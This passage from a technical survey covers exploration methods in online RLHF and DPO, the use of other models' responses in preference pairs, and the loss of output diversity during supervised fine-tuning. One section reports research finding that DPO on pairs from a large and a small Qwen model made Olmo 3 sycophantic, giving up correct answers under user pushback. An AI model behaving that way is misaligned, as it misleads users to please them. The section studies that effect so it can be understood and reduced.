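2. Get a preference label and add the pair to those from earlier rounds.
3. Choose the next policy π by minimising

L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x)

Here L_DPO is the usual DPO loss, summed over all pairs so far. The second sum runs over all the reference policy's responses so far, and α is its weight. With α = 0, this is online DPO except that one response in each pair comes from the reference.

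Minimising XPO's added term makes the reference's typical responses less likely, which shifts probability to other responses. A similar shift is dangerous in offline DPO because nobody judges the responses that gain probability. XPO instead samples from the new policy in the next round, and people compare the result with a response from the reference.

This counts as optimism because, in the formula behind DPO, a response's reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The term β log Z(x) is the highest value the penalised objective can reach on that prompt. If the reward of an ordinary response ỹ is fixed, a lower π(ỹ|x) means a higher β log Z(x). So a policy that makes ordinary responses unlikely behaves as if much better ones existed.

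In the two-response example where online DPO stalls, XPO succeeds almost immediately. The first pair almost certainly contains the common response twice, so XPO's added term alone determines the update and moves as much probability as possible to the rare response. In the second round, the current policy produces the rare response and the reference produces the common one, so the learner gets an informative label. If both samples came from the current policy, both would be the rare response and the label would be uninformative.

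But this example has only two responses, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. With more possible responses, a policy that avoids toasts with dictionary definitions could write a story toast or random characters. XPO's guarantee therefore depends on how varied the available policies are. Xie and colleagues measure this with *coverability*, the smallest coverage coefficient that a single sampling distribution could achieve against all the available policies. It is at most 2 in the two-response example. If every policy over 200-token responses were available, it would be about 10^940.

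XPO gets within ε of the best value in a number of rounds proportional to the coverability divided by ε², with further factors that include an exponential in the range of rewards. For linear softmax policies, which reweight the reference using d fixed features, it needs on the order of d²/ε² labels. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about a million labels, whether the reference gives the best response one time in ten or one time in a trillion.

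The proof assumes that the available policies include the best one, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is strong because the added term makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax policies, so training can stop short of the minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

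Three rounds of XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 SFT model, with a preference model as the labeller, gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without XPO's added term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with an AI judge, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Repeating a run with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be noise. An existing model from the same SFT checkpoint, trained on the best and worst of eight samples per prompt, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Drawing more samples is therefore a serious competitor to XPO, though that model's training used four times as many generated responses.

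### Few labels, but many generated responses

A human comparison costs dollars, while generating another response is usually much cheaper, so it makes sense to count the two separately. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) do this for linear softmax policies in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They assume that the learner receives a numerical reward for each response, although their main algorithm also extends to preferences.

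They prove that in the worst case, any learner with few labels must generate a number of responses at least of order

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where C_cov is the coverage coefficient of the best policy and R_max is the largest possible reward. The formal theorem, which also requires many features, has half this exponent. With R_max = 1, the exponential part is then about 150 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05.

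The proof uses an example with one good response among many others. The reference almost never gives this response, whose features point in the same direction as the true reward weights. A reweighted policy is likely to give it only if the policy's weights point in nearly the same direction. The learner could guess directions, but with 1,000 features and β = 0.1, a random guess has less than one chance in 10^300 of being close enough. Otherwise, the learner must either sample from the reference until the response appears, which takes about C_cov samples, or collect labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

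In this setting, the learner finds out a response's features only after sampling it. The bound doesn't apply if a person writes a good story toast.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sampling cost grows with C_cov while its number of labels doesn't. It first draws many pairs from the reference and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a new way. For a pair with feature difference v, novelty is

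√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), with Σ = λI + the sum of vvᵀ over the pairs already labelled

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose the only feature is whether a toast opens with a story, and λ = 1. After n labelled pairs with exactly one story toast each, the novelty of another such pair is 1/√(n + 1). If the threshold is 0.1, the learner stops requesting labels after 99 pairs. With one story toast per thousand samples, finding those 99 pairs takes about 49,500 draws of two toasts, but people only have to judge 99 of them.

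The second phase repeatedly fits a reward function to the labelled pairs, then draws responses from the reference and accepts those with high estimated rewards more often. If a response differs from its comparison partner in a way that is still too novel, the algorithm sets its estimated advantage to zero. Getting one accepted response takes roughly C_cov draws. The new rewards then improve the next fit.

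With 100 features, β = ε = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the main terms of the SpannerSampling theorem give about a million labels and, for the lease example, where C_cov is 800, about 8 × 10^16 generated responses. This is an upper bound, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis or algorithm could reduce it. Once trained, the policy still needs roughly C_cov draws from the reference to answer each prompt. SpannerSampling is therefore not yet practical, and mainly shows that labels and sampling can be traded against each other.

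### Why a better loss isn't enough

XPO explores only by adjusting the policy's weights during training, and it samples from the policy as usual. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores this way can always be efficient in both labels and computing time, whatever its loss function. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

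A logic problem can be turned into a set of responses such that, unless the policy's weights nearly solve the problem, the policy almost always gives a response that contains no information about the reward. Finding weights that produce informative responses is then as hard as solving the problem. SpannerSampling avoids this search by generating many responses from the reference and selecting among them.

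The theorem is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which bounds the number of labels needed and assumes the minimisation can be carried out. It is also a worst-case result. Ordinary neural network training is non-convex too and works well in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that XPO will fail on language models.

Exploring one token at a time can reduce the amount of sampling needed. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference does, the coverage coefficient for a 200-token response can still be 2^200, or about 10^60. Foster and colleagues describe a second algorithm for which the amount of sampling depends on the per-token factor of 2 rather than 2^200, even though it receives rewards only for complete responses. This relies on the strong assumption that the best policy is a linear softmax at every token, which may not hold even when rewards are linear in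 the features.

### Choosing pairs before training

Kim and colleagues instead choose part of the data in advance so that the responses vary along every feature. Their sampler uses a G-optimal design, a tool from experimental statistics that minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

In the lease example, with a single feature that runs from 0 for plain answers to 1 for expert answers, the design samples plain answers half the time and expert answers the other half. The feature's variance is then 0.25, about 38 times its variance under the reference, so each comparison provides roughly 38 times as much information about the feature's weight. The design omits careful answers because they would add less information.

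In each of two rounds, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design. The number of comparisons per round is of order dR²/ε², where R is the limit on the size of the policy's weights. This number doesn't include the coverage coefficient. Unlike ordinary on-policy DPO, the method doesn't need a large first batch.

The method assumes that the features are known and that, for every prompt, someone can list the possible responses and compute a design. The team must also obtain the responses that the design selects, even if one is an expert answer that the reference gives once in a million samples. The result is therefore compatible with Foster and colleagues' lower bound. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments tested on-policy training without this sampler.

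A more practical version is to generate a pool of responses and choose which pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested this in online DPO by selecting prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtering the pairs by the gap in reward. Random selection was a strong competitor at the same labelling budget. One likely reason is that selection can only choose among responses already in the pool.

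### Bonuses that favour familiar responses

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that some exploration bonuses don't encourage exploration. The bonus it analyses trains the reward model to fit the labels while maximising β log Z(x), the best attainable value. But the reward model can raise this value by adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus therefore has no effect on the policy.

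With other penalties, the bonus can be harmful. If the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference's responses, which is highest when the policy equals the reference. The bonus is then XPO's added term with the sign reversed, so it draws the policy back towards familiar responses.

The criticism applies to this theoretical form of the bonus, not to XPO's loss, which does lower the probability of the reference's responses. Li and colleagues treat the practical versions of XPO and two related methods, SELM and VPO, as special cases of their own fix, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). GEB adds a correction that depends on the reference policy and offsets the effect of the penalty. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred responses.

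The GEB experiments used three rounds of training, with a reward model as the labeller. Under the KL penalty, the best GEB version beat the starting model 81.0% of the time with Mistral Instruct, compared with 78.4% for online DPO. With the Llama 3 SFT model, the figures were 75.0% and 73.1%, while XPO and VPO did slightly worse than DPO. GEB sampled more responses that were unlikely under the reference, but the variety of wording hardly changed. The share of distinct four-token sequences was 84.2% for DPO and at most 84.5% for GEB.

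Li and colleagues tested poor coverage more directly in a maths experiment. They removed about 5,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 harder ones, and used a program to check the answers. Average pass@16 on three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. Each training pair contained one correct and one wrong response, so problems without a correct response could not contribute. The experiment shows that a bonus can help with uncommon answers, but not that it can find answers the model almost never gives.

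### Bonuses that depend on past comparisons

XPO lowers the probability of every reference response in the same way, regardless of how much is already known from the labels about similar responses. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to make the bonus larger where past comparisons are scarce. Their method, DEPO, uses the same novelty formula as SpannerSampling, with features taken from the SFT model's internal activations, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers.

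*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) had already used such activations to measure novelty, both to select varied responses and to add a bonus to rewards during RL. This offers a concrete source for the features, but they may not capture what people care about, since two toasts can have very different activations and be equally dull.

After three rounds with a reward model labelling the comparisons, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO scored 36.1%, XPO 38.2%, and POPO, an earlier method whose bonus ignores past comparisons, 40.1%. DEPO's comparisons also varied along more directions in feature space.

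The novelty measure may not have caused the lead over POPO. At the default setting, Zhang and colleagues scale the novelty bonus to about 0.02 for a typical past pair, then add it inside a logistic function in the loss. Adding 0.02 there changes the weight of that pair's bonus term by at most about 2%. Pairs with unusually high novelty could matter more.

They also tested which responses to pair. Sampling both from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5% over the starting model. Pairing a response from the previous policy with one from the reference, which resembles XPO's rule, gave 91.7% and a much lower average reward. After a few rounds, a response from the reference is easy to beat, so the label is predictable. The pairing that XPO's proof relies on may therefore waste labels later in training.

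| Test | Starting model | Labels from | Online DPO | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B SFT | Preference model | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Li and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B SFT | Reward model | 25.7% | 24.9–28.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B SFT | Reward model | 36.1% | 41.6% |
| Li and colleagues, maths pass@16 | Qwen2.5 7B | Automatic checks | 56.9% | 61.9–62.8% |
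| Zhang and colleagues, hard coding problems | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Automatic tests | 8.7% | 9.7% |

The experiments in the first three rows start from the same SFT model, but their online DPO scores differ by more than 10 points. The choice of labeller and other training details evidently matter more than the exploration bonus. On coding, DEPO beat DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems and 4.3 on medium ones, but by only 1.0 on hard ones, where exploration should have helped the most. None of these experiments used human labels.

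### Is a bonus necessary?

Some theory suggests that ordinary sampling is enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a learner that always samples from the best policy for its current estimates, with no exploration bonus. With a KL penalty, its regret, meaning its total shortfall over T rounds, grows only as log T. Optimistic methods have regret of the same order, and the two approaches performed about equally well in the paper's experiments.

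A bound of order log T is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example of online DPO stalling, because it leaves out constant factors. At β = 0.01, the total shortfall in that example can reach about 16,800 over 134,000 rounds. The natural logarithm of 134,000 is about 12, so a log T bound that covers this case needs a constant of at least 1,400. Ordinary sampling is efficient in the long run, but a team with six rounds of human labels may stop before it becomes efficient.

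Optimistic methods also generally have to solve a demanding optimisation problem in every round to estimate uncertainty, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. They instead propose a sampling rule based on the derivative of the penalty function, and prove that its shortfall after T rounds is of order 1/T. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends bonuses like XPO's to GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

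The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The team trained Gemma models online, using a reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion used offline.

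Exploration is only one possible cause of the tenfold gain. The method also updates both models as labels arrive and adds a small positive nudge to every reinforcement signal, while the offline baseline collects all its labels in advance. The result shows that Google is developing deliberate exploration, but not that the company uses it to train its released models. The large laboratories disclose so little about their preference data that it is hard to tell whether any of them does.

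## Can responses from other models fill the gaps?

One model may routinely give a kind of answer that another almost never gives, so responses from other models can fill gaps in the comparisons. A model can learn a surprising amount from pairs of these responses, even when weaker models wrote them. But the two responses in a pair also differ in length, tone and habits that nobody meant to teach, and the trained model can pick those up too. Almost all the evidence comes from AI labels or automatic checks, not human preferences.

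Borrowed responses may also be too unlike what the policy writes. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight in the update, however rare its responses are under the policy. Suppose the policy would produce each of two borrowed responses once in a trillion samples, and training makes the better one 22,000 times as likely. The policy will still produce it only once in about 45 million samples. The pair is useful only if training on it also improves the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

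### Pairs from a pool of models

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a widely used dataset of this kind. It contains four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of models, and AI ratings of each response. A reward model trained on this dataset alone predicted people's choices more accurately than other open reward models, by more than 6% on average.

Training a policy on UltraFeedback proved harder. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model family, compares several methods on this dataset, starting from an SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 on a set of benchmarks. Standard DPO scored 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5. Only a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length beat the starting point, scoring 57.3 at its best setting. The team tried six settings of that version and only one of standard DPO, so the comparison somewhat favors the length-normalized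 version.

For its own dataset, the Tülu team had four randomly chosen models answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer became the rejected response. For some prompts, the team also paired an answer from the Tülu SFT model with one from another model.

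Including the SFT model's own answers improved average benchmark performance over using other models' answers alone. Data counted as "strictly on-policy" if just one response in each pair came from the SFT model, so the test doesn't compare pairs written entirely by other models with pairs written entirely by the model in training. The model's own answers probably help because a label on one of them applies directly to something the model writes. For example, if the policy opens toasts with a dictionary definition and two other models never do, comparing those models' toasts can't directly teach the policy to stop.

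The final Tülu dataset beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspected that the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses were too weak to help the larger model. Later experiments suggest that weak responses can be more useful than this explanation implies.

### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests whether DPO can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses when the model being trained can already write answers at least as good as either. One test used only UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Another trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. The last row of the table shows a similar result from Ettinger and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 Think.

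| Model in training | Chosen and rejected responses | Before | After SFT on the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Weak part of UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Weak part of UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Its own over Llama 3.2 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B SFT | Qwen3 32B's over Qwen3 0.6B's | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

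The scores are averages over benchmarks, and the last row uses a different set. Some of the gains are small, but imitating the chosen responses made the model worse in every case.

A toy experiment shows how far DPO can extrapolate from a small difference. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headers per response. SFT on responses with three headers lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headers and the other had two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a header. When both responses in each pair had three headers, the average stayed at about 6. No pair contained a response with close to 81 headers, so the preference labels could not penalize the overshoot.

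Extrapolation was useful on realistic data. The team took the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, generated answers with Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the 3B model's answer as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu 3 8B SFT's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original dataset, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs.

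The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. A wider quality gap helped until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one made it worse. Both responses became less likely during that training. The team suspects this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the model would write, since DPO then suppresses good behaviour. If another team uses strong models to improve coverage, the rejected response may be the kind of answer its own model lacks.

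### Why two bad teachers can help

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves a version of the result for logistic regression. A student with weights θ₀ assigns label 1 to a data point x with probability p = σ(θ₀·x), and the correct label depends on the sign of θ*·x. Two teachers label each point, and training makes the stronger teacher's label y_c more likely and the weaker teacher's label y_r less likely.

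For a single label y, the gradient of the log-probability is (y − p)x. Subtracting the gradient for y_r from the one for y_c leaves

(y_c − y_r)x

The student's prediction p cancels out, and a pair has no effect when the teachers agree. If the data points follow a standard normal distribution, the average update is proportional to u_c − u_r, the difference between the teachers' weights after scaling each to length 1. Because u_c is closer to θ* than u_r is, this difference points partly towards θ*, no matter how inaccurate both teachers are.

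Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. The student's cosine initially improves at a rate proportional to

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s

where s measures how far the errors in u_c − u_r line up with the student's own. In high dimensions s is usually close to zero, so most pairs of teachers with a gap in accuracy can improve the student.

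The gain may be tiny, though. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. If all three models' errors point in unrelated directions, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With too much training, its original weights stop mattering and its accuracy falls towards 57%. But if the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they largely cancel, and the student can reach 87%. This may be a reason to choose teachers from the same model family, since their mistakes are probably similar, although a language model is far more complicated than this classifier.

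### How Olmo 3 uses the contrast

The chosen responses for Olmo 3 Think came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that scored 83.2 on the benchmarks in the table's last row, compared with 70.3 for the Olmo checkpoint in training. Imitating those responses still lowered every score. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the responses were weaker than the data Olmo had already learned from during SFT. DPO improved most scores, especially in maths and code, but accuracy on instructions with precise constraints fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

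Reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. After 1,000 steps, the averages were 74.1 and 71.9, with one run of each. The DPO model's outputs were less varied, yet its pass@K on AIME problems was higher than the SFT model's for K up to 32. This is good evidence that pairs from other models can improve coverage of correct answers, though 32 attempts are too few to measure the effect on much rarer ones.

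For the non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, the team first tried to modernise the Tülu method with a better judge (GPT-4.1) and a stronger pool of models. The resulting pairs raised the benchmark average from 51.9 to 55.4, no better than the older dataset's 55.5. Nearly all the responses were good, so the pairs had little contrast. Including responses from weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

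Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 Qwen pairs, while maths scores kept improving beyond that. The chosen response was also at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the less verbose model performed better after RL.

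### What the contrast teaches

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DPO has to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones to improve a model's maths. It trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 maths problems from a smaller Nemotron model, using every combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. Before training, the model scored about 71.1% on maths benchmarks. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions gave the best result, 73.0%, but all four combinations scored at least 71.9%, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones.

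Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. That can't fully explain the gain unless the incorrect solutions had better reasoning than the correct ones. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on maths solutions in general, regardless of which solution is preferred. A run with random labels would help separate this effect from that of reasoning quality.

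Their other experiments give better evidence that reasoning quality matters. An AI judge scored each solution on five qualities, including how well each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose solutions differed most on that measure did at least as well as training on all 16,500.

They also kept a 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones, which widened the average gap in step coherence from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. All the training problems were in maths, yet maths scores barely changed while science and coding scores improved steadily. A wide contrast can therefore teach things that the pairs don't obviously contain, including harmful ones.

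### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct became much more sycophantic during DPO. They asked it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%. The rate stayed about the same after later reinforcement learning.

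Most of the increase came from the Qwen pairs. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the smaller model's response was always labeled as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The explanation they propose follows from how delta learning labels its pairs. Model C writes every chosen response and model R writes every rejected one. Given two responses y₁ and y₂, one from each model, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

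[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] / [p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)]

These are exactly the odds that Bradley-Terry predicts if the reward is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)). Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

So DPO favours whatever C writes more often than R does, whether or not it's an improvement. Qwen3 32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Even if C gave in only 2% of the time, DPO would still favour giving in if R did so less often.

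To test this, the team trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. However, the ratio may partly reflect a gap in ability between the teachers, because larger models were often more sycophantic.

The formula describes responses to the prompts in the dataset, and almost none of those prompts resemble the test. Only 11 examples (0.004% of the data) had a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model wrongly backing down. The chosen responses also didn't generally agree with users more than the rejected ones did. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. The student must have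 generalised from subtler differences between the two teachers, but nobody has shown what they are.

This makes the problem hard to filter out. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible based on the model's internal activations didn't reduce sycophancy. Training on a random sample of about 75,000 Qwen pairs was enough to match the full DPO model's sycophancy rate. Six other preference-learning methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses increased it by less than half as much as DPO did.

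Tülu 3's original preference data came from a large pool of models, and DPO on that data slightly reduced its sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select responses from a large pool, but a team can only match the traits it thinks to measure. The experiments used students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test, so larger models may behave differently.

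### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

Running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO is a common way to reduce the mismatch between preference pairs borrowed from other models and the reference policy. The fine-tuned model then serves as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. This also improves coverage directly, since a model trained on many toasts that tell a story will write them more often.

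*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, using preference pairs collected for a different model family. Running SFT first gave more stable training, a lower final loss and more accurate implied rewards than either plain DPO or DPO with an added SFT loss. But these results measure how well the model fitted the pairs, not how well it answered questions. All three runs also used a very small penalty or SFT weight of 0.001, whereas β = 0.5 worked best in a separate test in the same paper.

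Results from Olmo 3 and the Llama models indicate that SFT on the chosen responses can make the model worse before DPO begins, by 5.8 points in Olmo's case. In the experiments with Tülu 3 8B SFT, further SFT helped only when the responses came from stronger models, and the gain grew with the quality of the responses. DPO with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model still beat SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter model. SFT before DPO makes most sense when the chosen responses are clearly better than the reference's own and the reference rarely produces anything like them.

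Sampling new pairs from the model being trained avoids the mismatch, but poor labels can still make the model worse. When Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from their model and selected pairs by whether the final answer was correct, DPO lowered the model's average score on three visual benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. When an AI judge used a detailed checklist for each question, DPO instead raised the average to 82.7.

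### Stronger and combined references

DPO can also use another model as the reference policy without borrowing its responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with different references. The table gives their scores on AlpacaEval 2, with the best β for each combination:

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
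|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was the strongest model, scoring 34.40 on its own, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own SFT model. The best reference for Mistral was the other Mistral model, while Tülu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. This is plausible but not established, since they tested only two models and two outside references.

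The best β was also higher with the better references, at 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference. This makes sense because staying close to the reference helps more when the reference is good. But Mistral's score of 20.25 is slightly below the 20.55 that its stronger reference scored alone, so training may mostly have brought Mistral up to that model's level. DPO uses only the reference's probabilities for responses already in the pairs, so even an excellent reference doesn't add a missing story toast to the data.

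*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers several references at once. Each has a weight α_i, the weights sum to one, and the objective subtracts β times the weighted average of the KL divergences from all of them. The best policy is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K · exp(r(x,y)/β)

A weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities replaces the single reference. Suppose one model gives an unusual answer one time in a million, another gives it one time in ten, and each has a weight of one half. After rescaling, the combined reference gives that answer about one time in 3,000. If the answer's reward is 1 higher than that of other answers and β = 0.1, the best policy gives it 88% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the first model alone is the reference.

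An earlier approximation to this objective used a harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the model that almost never produces the answer. With that mean, the combined reference would produce the answer only about twice in a million samples, and the best policy would produce it 4.4% of the time.

Even the geometric mean can remove coverage, because an answer with zero probability under one reference has zero probability under the combination. Choosing one of the two models at random for each response would average their probabilities and give the unusual answer 5% of the time. The paper also studies the penalty with the KL divergence reversed, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and a weighted sum of those penalties does depend on this average. In either case, training still has to find the unusual answer.

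## How should supervised fine-tuning be done to leave a better starting point?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually improves a model's individual answers but makes them more alike. This is a problem for RLHF because labellers can only compare what the model writes. Teams can keep more variety by making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate, using more varied demonstrations, or skipping examples the model has already learned. In tests with automatically checked answers, better SFT methods typically raised accuracy after RL by one to five points. There is much less evidence on how much they help when RL is based on preferences.

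### How likelihood training narrows a model

The SFT loss keeps falling as a demonstrated answer becomes more likely, even when the model already gives that answer most of the time. Raising its probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by less than 0.1, but it cuts the total probability of all other answers, including any that are just as good, from 10% to 1%.

Small datasets make this worse. If 1% of good wedding toasts open with a story, a set of 100 demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that fitted such a set perfectly would never open a toast with a story, and repeated passes over the data bring the model closer to that fit. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call this neglect of rare patterns "ignorance", as distinct from "forgetting", in which the model loses variety it had learned in pretraining.

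After six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, each model's answers to the same short writing prompt overlapped more in wording. For Mistral 12B, the overlap rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while an AI judge's quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured differences in meaning instead. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage of training and compared the answers using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

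| Model line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to RL with automatic rewards and keep nearly all their diversity. In the Think line, almost all the loss of diversity happens during SFT. Earlier research often attributed this loss to later stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that RLHF made answers more alike both for the same prompt and across prompts.

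SFT can also restore diversity. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, and its own SFT stage recovered about 40% of the diversity lost in the Think line's SFT. The Instruct demonstrations came from a wider range of sources, while two teacher models wrote the Think line's reasoning examples. This suggests that varied demonstrations help, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning. The benefit didn't last, because DPO then removed more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line.

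Counting different words would have missed much of this loss of diversity. In story writing, the Think model used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning.

### What the narrowing buys

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On the school maths questions in GSM8K, the base model got 56% of its attempts right and the final Think model 93%, although both solved at least 94% of the problems within 16 attempts. If every problem were equally hard, both answers would be correct in 31% of the base model's pairs of answers and 86% of the Think model's. If the aim is to learn which of two correct explanations people prefer, labellers would waste far fewer comparisons on the Think model's pairs.

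The trade-off is clearest in creative writing. An AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of their stories contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

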